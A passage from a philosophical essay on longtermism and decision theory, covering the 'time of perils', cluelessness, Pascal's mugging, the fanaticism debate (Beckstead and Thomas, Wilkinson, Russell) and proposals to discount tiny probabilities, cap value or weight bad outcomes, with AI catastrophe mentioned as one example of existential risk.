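| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The danger therefore has to be short and the later risk extremely low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death per day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first can expect a long and happy life if he survives the weekend. He has a 64% chance of doing so and good reason to spend heavily on improving that chance. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the time he has.

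Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would happen or how far it would lower the risk. A more united world might help, because a country with 5% of the world's population has little reason to protect the other 95%. But even perfect unity would only lead such a country to care about twenty times as many people, and the argument needs a much bigger change.

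Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. In his model, though, the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction expect it to come from new technology. Colonies on other planets would be good insurance against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI able to take over the Earth.

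Some people expect AI itself to end the perils. This argument matters most here, but Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists Carl Shulman's reasons for expecting lasting safety, two of which depend on AI. An AI with the right goals could block attacks by other AIs, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman also expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop man-made plagues. He thinks that if civilisation survives, the risk will quite probably approach zero within a few centuries.

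Matthew Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that humanity runs the risk of nuclear war every year, but may face the risk from superintelligence only once, when somebody first builds it, or never, if it turns out to be impossible. He thinks it reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance to some development that secures humanity's long-term survival.

Even 5% makes a large difference. Suppose that this century's risk is 20%, and that afterwards there is a 95% chance of the risk staying at 20% and a 5% chance of its falling to 0.01% for good. Surviving this century then secures, on average,

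v + (0.95 × 4v) + (0.05 × 9,999v) ≈ 505v.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. That increase is worth about ten centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed constant at 20%.

A commenter on Thorstad's forum essay *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* adds that it is strange to expect constant risk. If a sports team that should win 30% of its games wins most of them, the most likely explanation is that it was better than people thought, not that it was lucky every week. Likewise, if humanity is still here in 80 centuries, the risk was probably lower than 20% all along. This is a good reason to think that the future is longer than Thorstad's formula implies, but it doesn't by itself make a fractional cut in risk more valuable, because cutting a constant risk by f gains fv whatever the risk is. The cut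 becomes more valuable only if the risk is greater now than later, as it might be with AI.

Thorstad concedes that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. But he thinks that chance needs an argument, because few quantities in nature rise steeply, then fall almost to zero and stay there forever. If the risk rose again every few centuries, most of the gain would be lost. He describes his strategy as making longtermists "shed zeroes" from their estimates. An estimate can still be large after being divided by 100,000 to allow for the chance that the perils never end, and again for the chance that most future people never exist, but after several such concessions little may remain.

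Rendall admits that his figures are guesses, but they are more plausible than near certainty that the danger will never pass. They also depend on how humanity avoids catastrophe. A well-designed superintelligence might protect people for a very long time. Without that protection, governments that banned superintelligence would have to enforce the ban in every later century, with some chance of failure each time, which looks much more like Thorstad's model. A temporary pause avoids this problem only if researchers use the time to make AI safe.

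### Can anyone foresee effects so far away?

These calculations also assume that people can tell which acts make a good long-term future more likely. Philosophers call the worry that they can't "cluelessness". Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, a couple conceives a child on Tuesday rather than Wednesday. This will produce a different person, whose descendants may change history, but the parents have no more reason to fear one day than the other. Greaves thinks they may treat the unknown effects as equally likely to be good or bad and ignore them.

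In complex cases, we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Slowing down AI might give safety researchers time to solve their problems, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead. Treating these possibilities as equally likely would just be a guess. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* replies to Greaves by rejecting her distinction, and concludes that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she allows. It affects more than longtermists, because giving out bed nets has far-off consequences too, and any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences.

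Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, tries to measure how much this unpredictability matters. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life, while research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that humanity would then spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, but that each year some later event might wipe out the difference the research made.

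On Tarsney's estimates, the research is the better choice if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad replies that settlers would probably fill each new planet before moving on. If that takes a thousand years per planet, the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century. Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Whether anyone should act on such probabilities is a separate question.

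One reply to cluelessness is to find an act whose effects are easy to predict. Trammell, a commenter in the discussion that Mathers started, cites Greaves and MacAskill's argument that donating to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long run as donating to the best global health charity does in the near term. Thorstad accepts that there is a good longtermist case for the main American asteroid survey, but considers this unusual. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, and watching an asteroid does not change its course. Companies, governments and AI systems cannot be predicted that way, and they respond to being watched, so the example shows that some far-future effects are predictable but not that the effects of AI policy are.

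In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) gives no credence to forecasts of what an AI policy will do over billions of years, because experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty. But some long-range forecasts are easier than others. If humanity dies out this century, we can predict that there will be no humans in a million years, even though nobody can say what else the world will be like then.

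Barnett's stronger argument is that preventing an AI takeover may only postpone it. If humans will eventually lose control anyway, prevention gains them some extra time on Earth rather than billions of years in space. This is close to Thorstad's point about repeated risks. Denkenberger, a commenter who also expects humans to lose control eventually, replies that even if the chance of this is 99.9999999%, the stakes are still astronomical for anyone who thinks that humans would make much better use of the future than AI. That leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control, and one-billionth of Bostrom's 10²³ lives is still 100 trillion. But nobody could measure a probability that small or distinguish it from one a thousand times smaller.

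Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but now considers it "an impractical detour" in arguing about AI. He puts the current risk of catastrophe in double-digit percentages. Even a 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, without any forecast about distant centuries.

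## Must we accept gambles on tiny chances of enormous stakes?

The rule p × N > 1 favours diverting the trolley however small p is, provided N is large enough. Someone who accepts the rule for a one-in-ten chance of a hundred deaths may balk at it when p has twenty zeros after the decimal point.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God because heaven would be infinitely good. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue with the same title. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, but admits that there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance that the man is honest. The mugger therefore offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal refuses again because he doubts that the man has so much money, and he finds larger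 promises less believable.

The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to grant any number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days.

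Pascal values every extra day equally and can find no mistake in the sum, so he hands over the wallet.

In Yudkowsky's original version, the stranger threatens to use his magic to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars. The number 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is larger still. One formal version of Occam's razor assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that require longer computer programs to describe. But a very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stranger can raise the stakes enormously while barely lowering the probability. Most people would laugh at him, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow the formal rule would pay, and he had no solution.

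One commenter objected that refusing to pay seems as likely to save the people as to kill them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even a tiny tendency to do so is enough to favor paying when multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

A more promising idea is that a claim's probability should shrink as the number of people it affects grows. According to Wikipedia's article on Pascal's mugging, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of this in a comment under the post. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the chance that a particular person is in that position should be roughly inversely proportional to N. If the mugger threatens a trillion people instead of one, the probability falls by a factor of a trillion and the expected number of deaths stays the same, so he gains nothing by raising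 the number.

Yudkowsky explained the limits of such penalties in a 2013 follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, and you give this a probability below one in a googolplex. If he then snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared, you would apparently still have to believe the offer was bogus. Fifty-four independent clues, each twice as likely if the claim is true, would overcome a penalty of one in 10¹⁶, but overcoming a penalty of one in a googolplex would take more clues than there are atoms in the observable universe. You would also have to reject any evidence that humanity could have enough descendants to incur the same penalty, however ordinary the physics behind it.

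Under Hanson's version, how seriously you take the mugger depends only on his evidence, whatever number he names. Yudkowsky found it odd not to care whether the number was a thousand or a googolplex, but he couldn't think of a better approach.

In a later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic, though minute, chances that everyday acts affect it. His argument is much harder to dismiss than one that relies on magic and the Seventh Dimension.

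### The devil's deals

Muggers are easy to disbelieve, so these stories leave it unclear whether the mistake lies in the probability or in the multiplication. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) avoids this by fixing the probabilities in advance. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he offers another swap, again multiplying the years by 10 and lowering the probability by 0.1% of its current value. You keep accepting, and within an hour you have made 50,000 trades.

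| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | Just under 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | Just under 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, and each seems well worth making. Yet together they swap a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. There are only three ways to respond:

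- Refuse at least one of the trades. This is timidity, the view that a slight loss of probability can sometimes outweigh any increase in the payoff. People can reach it by ignoring tiny probabilities, capping the value of large payoffs or being extremely averse to risk.
- Accept every trade and the result. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous good.
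- Agree that each ticket is better than the one before, but deny that the last is better than the first. "Better than" is then not transitive: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The same choice arises for any sure payoff x and any probability p above zero. Unless a theory is timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slight loss of probability. So x for certain is worse than some larger payoff at 99.9%, which is worse than a still larger one at 99.8%, and so on, until the probability reaches p after a finite number of steps. If "better than" is transitive, the final payoff with probability p is better than x for certain. Since this holds however good x is and however small p is, the theory is fanatical.

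Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, though they think it fair to take the idea more seriously after seeing the alternatives. They also have a second argument against timidity. Suppose that a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and that a timid theory ranks this at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Now suppose the raffle changes so that it saves 10,000 people in 99 of every 100 wins and 999 in the other. This is surely better. A second improvement raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If each change was an improvement, the final raffle is better than the original, and the timid theory ranked them wrongly.

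### The same deals with losses

The same paradox arises for losses, including catastrophes. One certain death seems better than a 99.9% chance of ten deaths, which seems better than a 99.8% chance of a hundred. If every step in this sequence is right and the ranking is transitive, one certain death is better than a chance of less than one in 10²¹ that 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ people die. In the uncertain trolley, that means killing the person on the side track when the people on the main track are almost certainly in no danger.

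Jeffrey Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses the term negative fanaticism for the view that, for any certain loss and any probability above zero, there is some greater loss that would be worse to risk at that probability. His opening example is Kayla, who has a slight cough, probably from an allergy, and misses her mother's birthday in case she has COVID-19 and infects her grandfather. Most people would think her sensible, although her sacrifice will probably achieve nothing. The question is how far this reasoning extends.

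Someone who refuses to extend it must at some point prefer a 50% chance of any number of deaths, however large, to a very slightly higher chance of far fewer. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept than timidity about gains. One can believe that extra years of happy life matter less and less, but extra years of suffering do not seem to become less bad.

Accepting fanaticism doesn't settle any actual case, because it only implies that some N would be large enough. A one-in-10²¹ threat to all 8 billion people alive amounts to less than a hundred-billionth of an expected death. Using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth raises this only to 0.00001 expected deaths. Using the 10²³ people he imagined living across the Virgo Supercluster raises it to 100. Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is anywhere near that small is a separate question.

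### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Most philosophers who accept fanaticism do so because expected value theory requires it. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues from weaker assumptions that the alternatives are worse.

He starts with a choice he calls Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give away. You can buy bed nets, which will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research could allow infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that your donation makes the difference might be one in 10¹⁰⁰. The research has the higher expected value, and would even if the bed nets saved a billion people. A large enough finite number of future lives would give the same result.

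Wilkinson admits that this seems absurd, but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

Wilkinson's continuum argument is a version of the devil's deals. Saving 10 billion people with a probability of 99.9999% is better than saving one for certain, a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more is better again, and so on down to tiny probabilities. Wilkinson accepts that an opponent might reject one of the steps, so he adds a dilemma. Suppose that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. If it is sometimes better than saving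 one person for certain, then multiplying every number by 1,000 reverses the ranking, although the choice has the same structure. If it is never better, then there must be two almost identical probabilities such that saving any number of people at the lower one is never better than saving one person at the higher one.

The two arguments Wilkinson considers strongest are about ancient history and adapt an old objection to the view that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives count towards the average. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024) gives a simple version of the argument, adapted from one by Beckstead and Thomas about distant galaxies.

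Say that a timid theory ranks a certainty of 1,000 good lives no lower than a 99.9% chance of any greater number. There is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 people once lived good lives in a village on the Nile. You can't affect them, but you have two ways of creating good lives now:

| | The village existed (99.9%) | It did not (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good lives in the past | 1,000 | 0 |
| Option A adds | 1 trillion | 0 |
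| Option B adds | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total with A | 1 trillion + 1,000 | 0 |
| Total with B | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Option A is obviously better, since it has a far higher chance of creating far more lives. But counting the villagers, whom neither option affects, changes how the timid theory compares the two. Option B then guarantees 1,000 good lives in total, which the theory ranks no lower than A.

It is odd that what you achieve today should depend on whether the village existed. The Indology argument avoids this. It uses the Indus Valley civilisation of Bronze Age India, about which historians know even less than they do about Egypt. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 20, and you consider the gamble no better. (Wilkinson's argument is about tiny probabilities, but 10% keeps the numbers readable.) If you care about the total value of the world, you must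 add the value of whatever happened in the Indus Valley to each option. You have no idea whether it was good or bad overall. Suppose its value follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, and the chance that it exceeds a given positive amount halves each time that amount rises by about 14 lives.

| Total value, measured in lives | Chance if you save one person for certain | Chance if you take the gamble |
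|---|---|---|
| −20 or more | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| 0 or more | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| 20 or more | 19.3% | 21.6% |
| 40 or more | 7.1% | 7.9% |

The gamble is more likely than the safe option to reach each level, including those not in the table. It therefore stochastically dominates the safe option, so we must now rank it higher.

If years of excavation told you exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was, you would return to your view that the gamble is no better, because any answer, whether −30 or +50, adds the same amount to both options. You know this before you start digging, yet you must consider the gamble better until you have dug. Wilkinson thinks this is deeply irrational and more absurd than fanaticism. The same thing happens with a one-in-a-million chance if the possible payoff is large enough and your uncertainty about the past is much wider.

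Both arguments assume that you should judge your options by the total value of the world. Someone who cares only about the difference she makes can ignore the Indus Valley, although Beckstead and Thomas also point to objections to that view.

### What fanaticism costs

The main difficulty for fanaticism comes from the St Petersburg gamble. You toss a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss you win 2 units of value, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. The expected value is

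(½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Suppose that you play and win 1,024. Someone who maximises expected value would give up the prize to play again, even though a new game has only a one-in-512 chance of paying as much. She would do the same whatever she had won. A fresh game is better than every possible result of the first game, but it can't be better than the first game was, because they are the same gamble.

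This violates what Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, the principle that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. They show that any fanatical theory has a similar problem, even one that doesn't use expected value. Given any payoff, a fanatic must accept that there is a second payoff so large that a 50% chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a 25% chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble offering a 50% chance of the second payoff, a 25% chance of the third, and so on is then better than any of its own outcomes. To avoid this, the fanatic would have to reject the even more basic principle that if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens, then A is at least as good as B.

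Fanatics also have trouble with infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of some enormous finite reward is better than a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If they were fanatics, they would probably still spend nearly everything on looking for it. Today the practical difference might be small, since helping civilisation survive also gives it the best chance of finding infinite value, if such a thing exists. But the reasons for acting would be strange, because the best reason not to smoke might be that you could live until someone discovered how to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would matter little by comparison.

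*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) tries to fix part of this problem. Ordinary expected value gives every gamble with an infinite average the same value, so it can't rank a St Petersburg gamble below one that always pays a unit more. The paper replaces this single infinity with a range of infinite values, which allows finer comparisons. This requires giving up or restating the continuity axiom, a standard assumption of decision theory. You would still want to play again after any win, because every infinite value is greater than any prize you could win.

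Even someone who is nearly sure that a timid theory is right may have to act as a fanatic, if they give some credence to a fanatical theory and treat moral uncertainty like any other, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on modest assumptions, this person's overall scale of value is a weighted sum of the two theories' scales. The fanatical scale has no upper limit, so the sum has none either, and the person must act as a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently, for instance by following whichever theory one thinks most likely.

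### Russell's objections and Wilkinson's reply

The Egyptology argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected background to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that separability can't be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters and stochastic dominance holds. Wilkinson's reply includes a simple version of the proof. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a St Petersburg game for happy lives takes place. Game H takes place if the coin lands heads, and game T if it lands tails. The two games are equally good. Now suppose that H will also take place in a distant galaxy, with the same coin and the same result, whichever game you choose here.

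| Total number of happy lives | Chance if you choose H | Chance if you choose T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The pattern continues for larger numbers. H differs from T only in having a half chance of no lives where T has a half chance of two, so T is now better. A distant galaxy has changed the comparison even though the argument does not assume timidity. A defender of fanaticism could apply separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but Russell asks why distant events should be irrelevant only in those cases.

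Wilkinson's Indology argument for fanaticism relies on a different principle, which Russell calls negative reflection. If you would judge A no better than B whatever you learned, you should judge A no better than B now. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. Suppose there are two independent St Petersburg games, and one pays slightly more. The improved game is better because it dominates the other. But any prize it pays will be finite, and no finite prize is better than the other game, unplayed. So you would judge the improved game no better whatever you learned about its result, and negative reflection implies that it is no better now.

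Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. Weaker versions of both principles are consistent with it, and with some further assumptions they support it. One of his examples is particularly relevant to catastrophes. Suppose that n happy lives have a value of −2⁻ⁿ. Each extra life adds half as much as the one before, and the total never rises above zero, so there is a limit to what a tiny chance of more happy lives can justify sacrificing. Adding a known number of lives to both options also never changes their ranking. But if negative values of n stand for unhappy lives, each additional unhappy life doubles the loss, without limit. No lives have a value of −1, one unhappy life has a value of −2, and 20 have a value of about −1.05 million. A one-in-a-million chance of 20 unhappy lives, and otherwise none, has an expected value of about −2.05, so one unhappy life for certain would be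 better. In this example, limiting the value of gains doesn't prevent fanaticism about losses.

In his 2024 reply, Wilkinson accepts that separability is false as it stands and restricts it to backgrounds that are statistically independent of the choice. This restriction blocks Russell's counterexample, because the distant game depends on the same coin as the local ones. The restricted principle still covers the Indus Valley, whose history is independent of anybody's choice today.

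Russell could still ask why the restricted principle should be true if the general one isn't. Wilkinson answers that once you know what happened in the Indus Valley, you face the same choice as before, with a constant added to both options. Only the constant depends on what you learn, so learning it shouldn't affect your decision. But with the two St Petersburg games, each possible result leaves you with a different comparison, so this reasoning doesn't apply and no contradiction follows.

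The reply appears consistent, but it loses much of the original argument's appeal. Wilkinson set out to defend fanaticism without assuming expected value theory. He now concedes that restricted separability and stochastic dominance together imply almost everything that expected value theory does, including near-total indifference to risk. The Indus Valley example already shows this, since it implies that it is irrational to prefer saving one person for certain to a 10% chance of saving 20. Many people would choose to save the one without thinking themselves irrational, and they have as much reason to doubt restricted separability as to accept fanaticism.

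## Can small probabilities be ignored or large values capped?

Anyone who rejects fanaticism needs another way to choose. Philosophers have suggested ignoring small probabilities, capping the value of outcomes, giving extra weight to bad outcomes, and doing without a general rule. To compare these ideas, suppose that diverting the trolley kills one person for certain, and that not diverting it causes human extinction with probability p. Extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's figure for Earth's future population.

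| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths if nobody diverts the trolley |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 quadrillion |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion |
| One in a trillion | 10,000 |

Someone who maximises expected value diverts the trolley in all three cases. Most critics of fanaticism would object only to the last.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very unlikely cases as impossible. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) examines modern versions of this idea. Nicholas Smith argues that rational people may ignore small enough probabilities, and Bradley Monton argues that they should. In the simplest version, you choose a threshold, drop every outcome less likely than that, and maximise expected value over the rest.

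Nobody has found a principled way to set the threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. The French naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that danger. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton's threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 or 51 times in a row, but he thinks others may reasonably choose differently.

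Under Buffon's threshold, you would ignore a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction and leave the switch alone, but under Monton's you would still pull it and kill the person on the side track. Monton's threshold keeps nearly every risk that people argue about, though it rules out Bostrom's mugger, whose chance of keeping his promise was one in 10 quadrillion. It also doesn't prevent fanaticism about probabilities just above the threshold, where a large enough prize still outweighs any sure good.

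Whether a risk is small enough to ignore also depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. A 10% risk of extinction over a century is far above Buffon's threshold. But a century has about 877,000 hours, and if the risk is spread evenly, the chance of extinction in any given hour is about one in 9 million. Someone who treats extinction in each hour as a separate outcome would ignore them all. Kosonen calls this absurd, but finds no obviously correct way to divide up outcomes. Grouping outcomes of equal value doesn't help, because extinction an hour later has a slightly different value.

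Tail discounting avoids this problem. You rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, cut off a small probability at each end, and use what you cut off only to break ties. Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change their order. In the trolley case, extinction is the worst outcome, so you cut off a one-in-a-trillion risk of it. In reality, some futures might be worse than extinction because they contain enormous suffering, and others might be better. If both kinds are likely enough, extinction falls in the middle of the ranking, and you have to count even a tiny chance of it.

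Kosonen's main objection applies to tail discounting too. She adapts a series of trades, the Independence Money Pump, that makes people pay for something they could have kept for free. Suppose you use Buffon's threshold and care only about how much money you have. You hold a ticket with a one-in-5,000 chance of paying $1,000, and a trader makes you two offers:

1. You can swap your ticket now for an identical one, at a cost of one cent.
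2. If you refuse and your ticket wins, you can swap the $1,000 for a 40% chance of $10,000.

You know that you would accept the second offer, because a 40% chance of $10,000 is worth $4,000 on average. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave you with a one-in-12,500 chance of $10,000. That chance is below your threshold, so it is worth nothing to you, while your original ticket is worth 20 cents, so you pay the cent. But you could have kept the same ticket by refusing both offers, so you are certain to be a cent worse off than you needed to be.

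You could avoid this by resolving in advance to refuse the second offer and sticking to it. Kosonen shows that such resolutions can be much worse than losing a cent. Suppose that, if the same one-in-5,000 event happens, you can either take nothing or accept a gamble with a 49% chance of disaster and a 51% chance of a trivial benefit. Beforehand, the chance of disaster is about one in 10,200, which you ignore, while the chance of the benefit is just high enough to count. You would therefore commit to the gamble, however terrible the disaster, and would have to accept a 49% chance of it if the event happened.

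Huemer's objection to thresholds for individual risk applies here too. A bullet fired into the air above a crowd of 15,000 might have a 75% chance of hitting somebody, even though each person's one-in-20,000 risk could be small enough to ignore.

### What discounting implies for the far future

Kosonen thinks that arguments against longtermism based on discounting small probabilities all fail. One argument is that existential risks are too unlikely to count, but most published estimates for this century are well above any reasonable threshold. Another is that there may be too few future people once we ignore space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen answers this second argument by comparing two ways to spend $10,000. Bed nets would save about 2.5 lives, while AI safety work might lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion. If 11 billion people are alive at a time, the safety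 work saves more future lives in expectation, provided humanity can expect to last at least 265 years.

In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says the strongest argument that ignoring tiny probabilities undermines longtermism concerns the difference one person can make. A donor might accept that the risk of catastrophe is 10% but ignore the one-in-10-billion chance that her own money prevents it. Kosonen answers with the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. Many defence systems could fire at it, each with a tiny chance of success, and together they would probably stop it. If every operator ignores her own tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits. Kosonen concludes that ignoring tiny probabilities is implausible unless the operators have to consider what they can achieve together, in which case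 donors should do the same.

This is a good reply to an individual who uses discounting as an excuse, but the group's chance must also be above the threshold. Kosonen cautiously assumes a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe, and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. That lowers the risk by one in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. If the risk were 5%, the same proportional cut would lower it by one in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

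### Putting a ceiling on value

Someone who keeps every probability can still avoid long-shot gambles by capping how good or bad an outcome can be. Many decision theorists already accept a cap, because it follows from the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose that n deaths are as bad as

n ÷ (1 + n/10⁹).

Suppose one death counts as almost exactly 1, a billion deaths count as half a billion, and no number of deaths counts as more than a billion. Extinction is then about a billion times as bad as one death. A 10% risk of it counts as 100 million deaths and a 0.1% risk as 1 million, so you should still divert the trolley in both cases. A one-in-a-trillion risk counts as a thousandth of a death, so you should not divert it. That verdict depends on the ceiling, because with a ceiling of 10 trillion deaths the same risk would count as about ten deaths, and you should divert.

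The trouble comes when the world is already near the limit, because people whom nobody can affect then change the verdict, as the villagers on the Nile did. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies, Beckstead and Thomas point out, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people might be a trivial achievement. Losses cause a similar problem. Suppose that B people have already died on distant planets. Under the formula above, both a single death and extinction now count for less, but the single death loses more of its weight. You should divert the trolley if p is above roughly

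1 ÷ (10⁹ + B).

If B is zero, the threshold is one in a billion. If 10 trillion people have died on distant planets, the threshold falls to about one in 10 trillion, so you should kill the person on the side track to prevent a one-in-a-trillion risk. It is hard to see why those distant deaths should affect whether you kill him.

Some other formulas avoid this result when the number of distant deaths is known, for example if each death counts a fixed fraction less than the one before. But every limit on how bad things can get has a problem in another of Kosonen's cases. In this case, a coin toss will create a huge number of unhappy lives if it lands heads, and give one person a lollipop if it lands tails. If the number of unhappy lives is large enough, the limit implies that heads is already nearly as bad as possible. It then also implies that you should accept any increase in that number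 in return for a second lollipop on tails. The case doesn't involve small probabilities, since heads and tails each have a 50% chance.

Capping value may not favour ordinary good deeds over tiny reductions in extinction risk. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) supposes that extinction is unlikely and that the future will otherwise be very good. Saving one life will then most likely improve a world whose value is already near the cap, which adds almost nothing. Preventing extinction raises the world's value from far below the cap to near it, so even a tiny chance of doing so may be worth more.

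### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets people care more about an option's worse outcomes than their probabilities alone would justify. With two possible outcomes, an option is worth

value of the worse outcome + r(q) × (better − worse),

where q is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected value. If r(q) = q², the person is averse to risk.

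If you don't divert the trolley, the better outcome has probability 1 − p, so extinction gets a weight of

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

A 10% risk counts as 19%, a 0.1% risk as almost 0.2%, and a one-in-a-trillion risk as almost two in a trillion. The last risk is then as bad as about 20,000 certain deaths instead of 10,000. In this case, risk aversion strengthens the argument for preventing catastrophe.

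Risk aversion can also weaken the argument if catastrophe is already likely, because a risk-averse person values a small reduction in risk more when the world is already fairly safe. Under the same function, a tiny reduction in a risk P counts for 2(1 − P) times its ordinary expected value. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the reduction counts for 1.8 times that value, but if the risk is 90%, it counts for only 0.2 times that value.

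This theory doesn't rule out fanaticism either. It gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of a benefit a weight of only 10⁻²⁴, but as Beckstead and Thomas point out, a large enough benefit can still make up for the small weight. Only a ceiling on value, or a function that gives some small probabilities no weight, would prevent fanaticism.

So far extinction has been the worst outcome. Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, points out that most ways of making a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, though perhaps by less. For example, suppose that extinction is worth 0, a happy future 100 and a miserable future −100, and that humanity's future will be happy with probability 60% if it survives. Survival then has an expected value of 20. With r(q) = q², it is worth

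−100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28,

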